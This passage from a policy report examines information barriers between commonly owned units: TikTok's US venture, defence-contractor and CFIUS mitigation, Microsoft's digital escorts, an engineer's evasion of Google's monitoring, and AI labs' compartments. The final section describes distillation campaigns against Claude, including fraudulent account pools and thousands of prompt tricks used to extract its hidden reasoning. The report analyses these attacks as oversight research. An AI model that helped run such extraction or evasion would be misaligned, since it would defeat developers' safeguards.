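The facts in the opinion came from a 6 March letter by the venture's own general counsel. Four days later the Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that, according to the letter, the app no longer posed the risks behind the ban. The July opinion put that advice into writing. It cites no independent inspection or audit results and does not mention the algorithm licence. The office acknowledged that different facts could call its reading of the law into question.

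A former TikTok employee in the United States has described the arrangement very differently. He joined a lawsuit against the government as John Doe, a pseudonym he uses because he has family in China. According to Ballou, the lawyer who filed the suit, the venture's data scientists are mostly new and need help from ByteDance staff, including some in China, to write searches of American users' data. Ballou says they often send the results back to ByteDance for testing and debugging.

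The general counsel's letter says that ByteDance's staff may not "directly" access data in the secure American environment. That could be true even if Doe's claims are all correct, because the venture's own employees would be taking the data out. Project Texas had the same weakness if managers told staff to bypass the approved channels.

Doe also alleges that the venture and ByteDance share machine-learning models, legal and human resources staff, and software for communication and expenses. He says the two companies jointly approved a feature that collects users' precise locations. He also notes in the lawsuit that American app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as TikTok's publisher, which anyone can check.

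Doe lost his job after the deal and says it reduced the value of his ByteDance stock, so he has reason to resent the deal. No court has tested his claims. The government has asked the judges to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs filed too late and have no right to sue. The case was still open in mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

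TikTok's own statements support part of Doe's account. In May 2024, when the company was trying to overturn the law, it told the court that new engineers would need years to learn to maintain the app and would need ByteDance's software tools, which it said the law prohibited. The joint venture took over only 20 months later. TikTok had reason to exaggerate the difficulty in 2024, and the venture now has reason to exaggerate its independence. Still, people with different interests described the need for shared tools in 2022, 2024 and 2026, so it is probably the best-supported weakness in the arrangement.

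### Why two administrations disagreed

The change of ownership gave the Trump administration a reasonable argument for accepting what its predecessor had refused. ByteDance had owned all of USDS, so nobody inside USDS had a financial reason to resist ByteDance's orders. The new owners could lose a lot of money if the venture broke the law and the government banned the app. But they would not necessarily object to sharing data with ByteDance if this improved the app.

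The two administrations also asked different questions. Biden's officials asked whether they could trust ByteDance and detect a violation. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion mainly addressed who controlled the venture, which is much easier to establish because officials can check a list of shareholders. The 2024 law encouraged this focus on control by setting a numerical limit on foreign ownership, and ByteDance kept a stake just below that limit. The law's ban on any operational relationship was harder to satisfy, but the law let the president decide whether a deal complied.

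Political preferences also mattered. In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to give up any assets that supported TikTok's operation in the United States. In 2026 he wrote that he was happy to have helped save the app. Ballou alleges that several investors, or their leaders, had donated to Trump's political causes or put money into his businesses, and that the White House turned away a group offering $6 billion more. The government's motion to dismiss the case concerned deadlines and the right to sue, so it did not settle these allegations.

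The Biden administration's objection about monitoring applies to the joint venture too. The venture has promised audits by outside security experts and regular public reports, but its announcement gives no government agency a role in checking what passes between its staff and ByteDance.

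## Barriers at defence contractors and cloud providers

For decades the United States has let foreign companies own American firms that do classified work. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* describes what officials call foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) as a condition in which a company's foreign connections could expose classified information. The larger the foreign stake, the more control the owner must give up. Government inspectors can enter these firms and withdraw their permission to operate, a power that no agency has publicly claimed over TikTok's joint venture.

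### What the foreign owner gives up

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most classified contracts. If a British company wants to invest in an American radar maker that has such contracts, DCSA chooses an arrangement based on the size of the stake.

A board resolution may be enough if the British investor has only 10 percent of the votes and can't elect a director, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. In the resolution, the radar maker's board formally commits to keeping the investor away from classified information. The most common arrangement is a stricter version called a special board resolution, according to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by ISI, a consultancy that advises contractors.

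An investor with enough votes for a board seat, but not for control, needs a security control agreement. The investor keeps its seat, but the company must add an outside director approved by DCSA, who must be a US citizen with a security clearance and no ties to the investor. The U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* notes that this agreement does not limit the company's access to classified information.

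If the British company buys the whole radar maker, it can sign a special security agreement. Its representatives may stay on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The radar maker also loses automatic access to the most sensitive material, such as top-secret files and nuclear weapons data. As ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work* explains, the radar maker generally needs an official finding that access would serve the national interest.

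The alternative is a proxy agreement or a similar arrangement called a voting trust. The owner hands its votes to cleared US citizens, who join the board and run the company independently of the owner. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) says the owner gives up "most ownership rights" under these arrangements, and classes them as negating foreign control rather than mitigating it.

| Arrangement | Foreign stake | Board seats | Day-to-day control | Information |
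|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too small to elect a director | Owner has none | Owner has none | Owner barred from classified information |
| Security control agreement | Minority, with a right to a seat | Owner keeps its seat; outside director added | Owner has some influence | Same bar on the owner; no limits on the company |
| Special security agreement | Majority or effective control | Outside directors outnumber the owner's | Owner keeps influence over ordinary business | Same bar on the owner; company's own access limited |
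| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Majority or effective control | US citizens cast the owner's votes | Owner gives it up | Same bar on the owner; company may handle the most sensitive material |

Under a special security agreement, a majority owner can stay involved in the company, but the government keeps the most valuable secrets out of it. A proxy agreement gives the company access to those secrets and removes the owner from management, so no executive oversees both sides of the barrier. This leaves the owner with little more than a financial interest. An AI company that wanted to pool research between units in two countries would gain almost nothing from owning a unit on these terms.

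### How often inspectors come

The most recent official figures are in *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the average facility would be reviewed every 2.7 years, although Pentagon guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. In 2023, DCSA completed only about a third of the reviews it was supposed to do.

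DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more security weaknesses for every year a review is late. In 2023 DCSA gave the Pentagon three options for expanding the agency's workforce, but two years later the Pentagon had adopted none of them. DCSA prioritizes foreign-owned facilities that have gone more than 18 months without a review, so those facilities may do better than average. A 2005 report, also titled *Industrial Security*, had already concluded that the Pentagon could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient.

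DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved classified information on an unclassified computer system. Inspectors were also tracking 1,032 unresolved weaknesses in September 2025, including 162 in how companies decided who could see classified information. The figures don't separate foreign-owned firms from the rest, so they can't show whether one arrangement works better than another.

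The number of self-reported violations suggests that many contractors are honest about accidents. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate leaks, because a subsidiary passing secrets to its parent would be unlikely to report itself.

### Agreements with CFIUS

CFIUS, the committee that negotiated with TikTok over Project Texas, can impose similar conditions on foreign takeovers that involve no classified work. The buyer signs a mitigation agreement, and government agencies monitor compliance. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists typical terms. A company may have to keep its computer networks separate, restrict communication with its foreign investor, get approval before foreign nationals visit, or appoint a government-approved security officer.

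At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, interviewing executives and junior staff and checking who could access buildings and systems. They made 79 visits in 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the 2025 rate, an average agreement would get one visit about every six years. Between visits, the agencies rely mainly on company reports, outside auditors and monitors.

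The largest penalty CFIUS had ever imposed became public in August 2024. T-Mobile, an American phone company majority-owned by the German company Deutsche Telekom, agreed to pay $60 million for breaking an agreement it had signed in 2018 while preparing to merge with Sprint. The agreement required T-Mobile to take appropriate measures against unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. CFIUS found that T-Mobile had failed to do so between August 2020 and June 2021, and had delayed the government's investigation by reporting some of the incidents late. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

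T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that it had reported them in time (Insurance Journal, 2024). CFIUS complained only that some reports were late, so the government probably learned of at least part of the problem from T-Mobile itself, while the public found out three years after the last incident.

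CFIUS's published summary leaves out who obtained the data and whether any of it reached Deutsche Telekom. The case is therefore evidence that T-Mobile's access controls failed, but not that its foreign owner exploited the failure. It also suggests that barriers are especially vulnerable while a company is merging its computer systems. The penalty was small for a company of T-Mobile's size, about 0.3 percent of the $23 billion it had paid for Sprint.

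In one of two smaller cases from 2024, a company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left the company without a security director and the board's security committee unable to function. The company paid $8.5 million. Independent directors are a weak safeguard if the owner can dismiss them, so one advantage of a proxy agreement is that it takes away the owner's votes.

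In the other case, a foreign buyer and its partners were supposed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the takeover closed. They failed to ensure this, so the buyer could have gained access to the assets. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and the parties accepted an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive. Having to sell its interest was probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

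Many breaches bring no penalty. CFIUS closed one case with a letter after a company failed to keep protected information on a separate network, and another after a company failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. It says it generally does this for first-time, accidental breaches that did no harm. This leniency may encourage companies to report their mistakes, but it also means the list of penalties omits some failures.

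### When talking counts as exporting

If a company in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national, US export law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California who explains a controlled chipmaking process to a visiting Chinese colleague may need the same licence as one who sends the drawings to Shanghai. Letting the colleague read the drawings on a screen can also count as an export. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

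This rule fits AI training methods better than copyright or a limit on file transfers does, because it applies to what people learn. But it covers only technology the government has chosen to control, and it exempts published information. If a government controlled a whole category, such as methods for training the largest models, ordinary discussions in a laboratory with international staff could require licences.

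### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft, which runs much of its cloud computing with a global workforce, found a way to keep using engineers who were neither. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025), by Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain the department's systems for nearly a decade.

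The engineers, who could not log in to the systems directly, worked through "digital escorts" in the United States who had security clearances. An engineer described a job, such as installing an update or searching logs for a fault, and sent the commands to an escort, who pasted them into the government's cloud. The systems held the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supported military operations.

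Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who were paid barely more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would not know if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

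An engineer could have tampered with the system through a malicious command, and one diagnosing a fault could have learned a good deal from what the escort reported back. Microsoft replied that its overseas staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts to protect both. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the idea, pointed to other safeguards, including logs of everything done on the system, but such logs are useful only if someone who understands the commands reads them.

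A former Microsoft employee who worked on its cybersecurity strategy told an executive that the idea was too risky. In about 2016, a project manager helping to hire escorts warned the company that people paid so little would not have the "right eyes" for the job.

ProPublica argued that the arrangement left the data open to Chinese espionage, but did not claim that anyone had stolen or damaged it. An engineer in China, like ByteDance, would find it hard to refuse a demand from the state.

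### Who approved it

Microsoft said that it had told the government about the escorts and that the government had agreed, which was true only in a narrow sense. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. A few paragraphs, two-thirds of the way through, stated that an approved operator would escort "non-screened personnel". The plan did not mention China or that these people could be foreigners working abroad. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages the Pentagon's computer networks, reviewed and accepted the plan.

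John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts. He called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A regulator that relies on a company's description of its barrier can approve one quite different from what the regulator imagines.

The outside assessor that government rules require should have helped, but cloud companies choose and pay their own assessors. Microsoft hired Kratos and says it demonstrated the escort process to the firm, though not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with the assessors said, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos strongly denied this and said an independent industry body had accredited it. It did not answer questions about whether its assessors had known the unscreened staff could be foreign.

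Officials can also approve a system when they know their information is inadequate. In 2024, federal reviewers of another large Microsoft cloud product complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive information as it moved between servers. The government authorized the product anyway, as Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*.

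### What changed afterwards

In July 2025, the same month as the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. China-based staff had also supported other federal agencies, including the Justice Department. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a letter about a "breach of trust" and that the Pentagon would investigate whether any of the engineers had compromised national security.

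In September the Pentagon barred cloud companies from using staff from adversary countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give access to. Companies must also record the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, and the commands they ran, according to ProPublica. The new rules still allow escorting, but they address its worst weakness.

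Congress went further in December 2025 with a ban in the annual defence law. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, say it covers anyone based in China or another adversarial country. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes a ban based on location. But GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, describes a ban based on citizenship, which applies even when an American supervises the work.

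The difference between a ban based on location and one based on citizenship matters to anyone who might copy the rule. A ban based on location would stop an American engineer from working in Shanghai but allow a Chinese citizen to work in Seattle. A ban based on citizenship would do the reverse. Location probably better indicates whether a state can compel someone to talk, although a state can also pressure citizens abroad through their relatives at home.

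### Comparing the cases

| Case | Separate ownership or control? | Competent supervision? | Could the government end the business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy agreement | Control, but not ownership | Cleared directors run the firm; government inspections are often late | Yes, by revoking its clearance |
| Special security agreement | Partly; the owner is a minority on the board | Outside directors oversee security; government inspections are often late | Yes, by revoking its clearance |
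| T-Mobile | No; Deutsche Telekom is the majority owner | Inadequate for about ten months | In theory, but millions of people use its network |
| Digital escorts | No; Microsoft arranged both sides | No; many escorts could not judge the work | The Pentagon could cancel contracts, but it relies on Microsoft |

The most obvious weakness in the Microsoft case was the lack of competent supervision. The escorts had the right citizenship and clearances, and the engineers never accessed the system directly, so the barrier met its formal requirements. But it gave little protection, because only the engineers understood the work. Segregated AI development could easily have the same problem. If one country's unit were well behind the other's, its staff could not properly review the code or training data they received, and the engineers best able to help them would be the ones they were supposed to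 check.

The threat of ending a company's business is most credible against a specialist contractor, which may have few other customers if it loses its clearance. The Pentagon would find it much harder to do without Microsoft, but Microsoft still stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon work within weeks of the first report. The government apparently had enough leverage all along, but for nearly ten years the officials who might have used it didn't know about the practice.

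The evidence on ownership is weaker. No public figures compare leaks under proxy agreements with leaks under special security agreements, so the case for separating control rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on the example of the company whose shareholders removed its independent directors.

All of these cases involve failures that someone discovered, and they came to light haphazardly. Contractors reported their own accidents, while journalists exposed the escorts. CFIUS keeps most of its work confidential, and it could name T-Mobile because the company had already disclosed its agreement. A foreign-owned radar maker that kept its secrets for 30 years would not make the news, nor would one whose leaks went unnoticed.

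The number of known failures is a poor guide to how often barriers fail unless we also know what share of failures CFIUS catches and punishes. Its public list includes five penalties between 2018 and 2024 for failures of a barrier or its oversight. Suppose it monitored 200 agreements in each of those seven years. That would be one penalty a year for every 280 agreements. If CFIUS caught and punished one failure in ten, about one agreement in 28 failed each year. If it caught and punished one in a hundred, more than one agreement in three failed each year.

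## Barriers inside AI companies

Pentagon inspectors visit defence contractors and count their security violations, but no inspectors do this at AI companies. Outsiders learn about barriers inside AI companies mainly from press reports, company announcements and one criminal trial. The trial is the best source because witnesses described in detail how an engineer got past Google's controls.

### Need-to-know projects

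In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided its sensitive work into compartments, a practice called "information tenting". Staff can access only the projects they are cleared for, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved an internet connection, mainly to protect model weights.

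SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the report relied on several unnamed people close to the company. They said OpenAI had sped up the changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Tenting would not have prevented this kind of training, since OpenAI sells those outputs to the public. It is better suited to keeping training methods from spreading among staff. OpenAI has not published how many people have access to each tent, or how often staff have shared information with people outside it.

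Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required approval from two people, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The speed limit is a good defence because weights are so large. Two terabytes would take about six months to transfer at one megabit per second. But Anthropic's security standard at the time explicitly did not cover sophisticated insiders, the people a foreign government would worry about most in segregated development. Requiring two approvals also achieves little if both approvers report to an executive who wants the transfer.

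The companies' most capable models now do much of their work in-house, where outsiders see even less. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use such models, how senior they are, and whether access comes in tiers. More sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted third parties. California already requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, but the law does not specify what information about these models the summaries must include. To judge a barrier between two AI units, a government would need at least the basic information about access that Charnock and colleagues want disclosed.

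### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the software that runs them. The trade secrets listed in the indictment did not include model weights.

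Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and was running it while still employed by Google. He didn't tell Google about either company. In a document for Zhisuan's chat group, he wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

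Google monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. Ding avoided this monitoring by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. According to Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, a Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author.

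Google first caught him in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google did not find them for another three weeks. Trial evidence summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* indicates that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement.

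On 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had publicly presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It then cut off his access, searched his network activity records and found a year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access limited by job | Ding's job entitled him to see the files |
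| Monitoring of data transfers | Missed a year of uploads, then caught one in December 2023 |
| Badge scans compared with login locations | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days when he was in China |
| Contract forbidding conflicting outside work | Ding did not disclose his two Chinese companies |
| Signed statement that he had deleted the files | False |
| Records of network activity | Revealed the uploads once someone searched them |

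The colleague with the badge was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google discovered the trick by watching footage from an entrance camera.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026,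 *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on the five Chinese entities in his business network (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The defence argued that Google had barely protected the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) recounts that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work involved them. Both statements could be true if Google defined that group very broadly. The jury evidently thought Google had done enough,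 but trade secret law requires only reasonable measures. A government relying on a barrier against a rival state should demand much more.

Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But it went unnoticed for about 18 months at a company with far more security staff than most. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, so nobody has shown that a competitor gained from them.

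Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers keep tamper-proof logs and run programmes to detect insider threats. Google's logs let it reconstruct what Ding had done, but only after it had another reason to suspect him. Google also wanted to catch him, whereas if a parent company quietly approved a transfer between two of its own units, the people with access to the logs would have no reason to search them.

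### Scale AI's customers

AI developers also share secrets with suppliers. Scale AI hires people to write and grade examples for training models, so its customers have to tell it what they want their models to learn. A rival who saw those instructions could work out a good deal about a customer's plans.

In June 2025 Meta, which competes with many of Scale's customers, paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Scale said that it remained independent and that Meta would get no access to other customers' confidential data.

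Several customers started pulling away from Scale before finding out whether this was true. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Reuters' sources said that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale but said it had started doing so before the deal. Its departure is therefore the best confirmed, but it may have had other causes. The evidence that the investment drove Google away comes from unnamed sources.

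Nobody had shown that Scale gave Meta anything. The customers were reacting to the new owner's incentives, and perhaps to Wang's position on both sides of the barrier. They may also have doubted Scale's ordinary security. Later that month, Business Insider found that Scale kept confidential project documents for several customers, including Meta, in online files that anyone with the link could open.

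Scale's customers were willing to leave on suspicion alone, which supports Judge Nichols's point in the UnitedHealth case about the fear of losing customers. But Scale's owners still accepted Meta's money despite that risk, and it was about 70 times Google's planned spending for the year. Scale's customers could also switch to other data suppliers fairly quickly. A government that had allowed half of a frontier AI project onto its territory might find it much harder to replace.

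### Keeping out companies by ownership

Anthropic has avoided having to judge some firewalls. In September 2025 it stopped selling its services to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, including China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't qualify by promising to deny its parent access.

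Anthropic argued that such a subsidiary could face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, whatever its managers wanted. US officials had the same concern about ByteDance. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ownership is much easier to check than a barrier because Anthropic can look at company records and does not have to know what employees say to each other. It may still have to trace a stake through several holding companies. But a numerical limit misses other kinds of influence. A company with a 49 percent Chinese owner would pass this test, even if that owner supplied its engineers and most of its income.

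The rule also works only if customers are honest about who and where they are. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose work looked like possible bioweapons research, though it did not know whether they intended harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that they had evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic caught them because of what they asked about, and someone who evaded the same restrictions to ask ordinary programming questions would have been harder to spot.

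Companies with AI staff in China have sometimes moved people instead of setting up firewalls between offices. In 2024 Microsoft asked hundreds of its China-based cloud and AI staff to consider relocating to other countries. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, relocated some of its core engineers and laid off most of its remaining staff in China. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December and said no Chinese ownership would remain.

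Relocation puts people beyond the reach of one state's police, but they take their knowledge with them. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the Manus deal complied with its technology export rules. A government that treats a team's departure as an export may well object to segregated development too, since the project would start with researchers who had already worked together.

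### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its biology lab had used about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours, and that the agents had found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The pattern appears to be part of an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes.

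*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

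Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In effect, it described a firewall between the business that serves scientists and the lab that competes with them. Change Healthcare was in a similar position when it handled the claims of UnitedHealthcare's rivals.

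| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learned of the work in training | Training data; the team's account settings | Anthropic; the team knows its settings |
| Anthropic's biologists read the chats | Records of who opened them | Anthropic |
| People steered the search | Instructions to the agents; staff recollections | Anthropic |
| The agents found it independently | A repeat of the search | Partly open to outsiders |

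The Copenhagen team could show what it had told Claude and when. Its account settings matter because Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, while business customers had different terms. An outsider could also repeat the search with a version of Claude trained before the team shared its work. If that version found the same pattern from the same instructions, Claude could have made the discovery without training on the chats. If it failed, the older model might just have been less capable.

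Outsiders could not check the main claims because Anthropic holds the training data and the access records. Coincidence is also quite plausible when two groups look for similar systems in similar data. Mestre's complaint is therefore a reason to inspect Anthropic's records, but not good evidence that the firewall failed. Anthropic's denial can't settle the question either. An independent auditor with access to those records could check the claims much more thoroughly.

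### What compartments cost

Strict compartments slow research because people do better work when they understand its purpose. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalls young technicians at Los Alamos who did calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They had also found better ways to organize the work, so secrecy probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But Feynman thought they looked for those improvements because they now understood the goal.

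Separate units also repeat each other's experiments. Suppose two units each have enough computing power for 100 experiments, and both choose at random from the same 150 promising ideas. On average, they will have 67 ideas in common, so together they will test only 133, when they could have tested all 150 by coordinating. Failed experiments are especially wasteful because companies rarely publish them, so the other unit has no way to learn that an idea didn't work.

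The harm to safety could be more serious. Feynman also describes visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, where secrecy had kept workers from learning how uranium could start a nuclear chain reaction. They were storing it in dangerous quantities. The army had to let him explain some of the physics before the plant could be made safe.

An AI safety team confined to one unit would have a similar problem. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one test out of 1,000, and two units each run 1,000 tests on similar models. Each unit has a 63 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, but managers might dismiss a single case as a fluke, and the chance of seeing it at least twice is only 26 percent. If the units pooled their results, that chance would rise to 59 percent.

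A joint safety office could pool the results, but its staff would then know both units' secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside reviewers details that a company would not publish, which might work here if the reviewers had no role in either unit's research. The reviewers would still have to tell the units about any faults they found. Telling a unit to stop a training run reveals little, but engineers who need to fix the fault will want to know what caused it, and the cause may be the other unit's training method.

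## How AI models and agents carry information across a barrier

Two AI units in different countries could ban all contact between their staff and still exchange information through the models they use, without any employee breaking a rule. One model can learn from another's answers, and the same AI agent, a model that carries out tasks such as writing code or running experiments, may work for both units.

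### Learning from another model's answers

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In distillation, developers collect the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher, to many questions and train a weaker model, called the student, to predict the same tokens. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because a student trained only on the solution to a hard programming problem learns little about how to reach it.

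Companies routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones. The developers of the cheaper model don't need the large model's weights or any knowledge of how it was trained. A firewall could therefore protect both the weights and the training methods and still let through much of the large model's ability.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of covertly distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and an answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the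 accusations.

In June Anthropic told US lawmakers about a later, much larger campaign, in which operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The campaign probably grew, because most of those exchanges must have come after 5 June unless Anthropic had missed a great many earlier ones.

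The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory that September. They said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and had significantly shortened their development times. Some details in the advisory can't be right, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and both models came out later.

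Anthropic has commercial reasons to accuse its rivals, and it has long supported limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly detailed. It says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its product plans. How much the Chinese models gained is harder to establish, because their developers also had capable researchers and other training data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, including gains in subjects the exchanges barely covered.

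Blocking accounts did not stop the campaigns. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also tries to hide Claude's full reasoning, so one company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting it, and then used the few that worked on a larger scale. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations without ever contacting Anthropic. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to American models at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, a discount funded partly by selling the conversation logs to model developers.

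### A model that a partner may use but not inspect

Anthropic was trying to keep out unauthorized users, but in segregated development one unit might have permission to use the other's model over the internet while the weights stayed abroad. That unit would not need false accounts. If it had 2,000 engineers who each made 500 requests a day, most of them sent automatically by coding tools, it would reach the 16 million exchanges described in the February report in 16 days and 151 million in about five months. The engineers' ordinary work would produce the records of coding and reasoning that distillers want, so high volume would not reveal that anyone was distilling the model.

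The two units could agree not to train on each other's answers, but someone would have to check the training data of a unit abroad. The answers also don't have to appear in that data as text. For example, DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers, and those grades, which can be single numbers, could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

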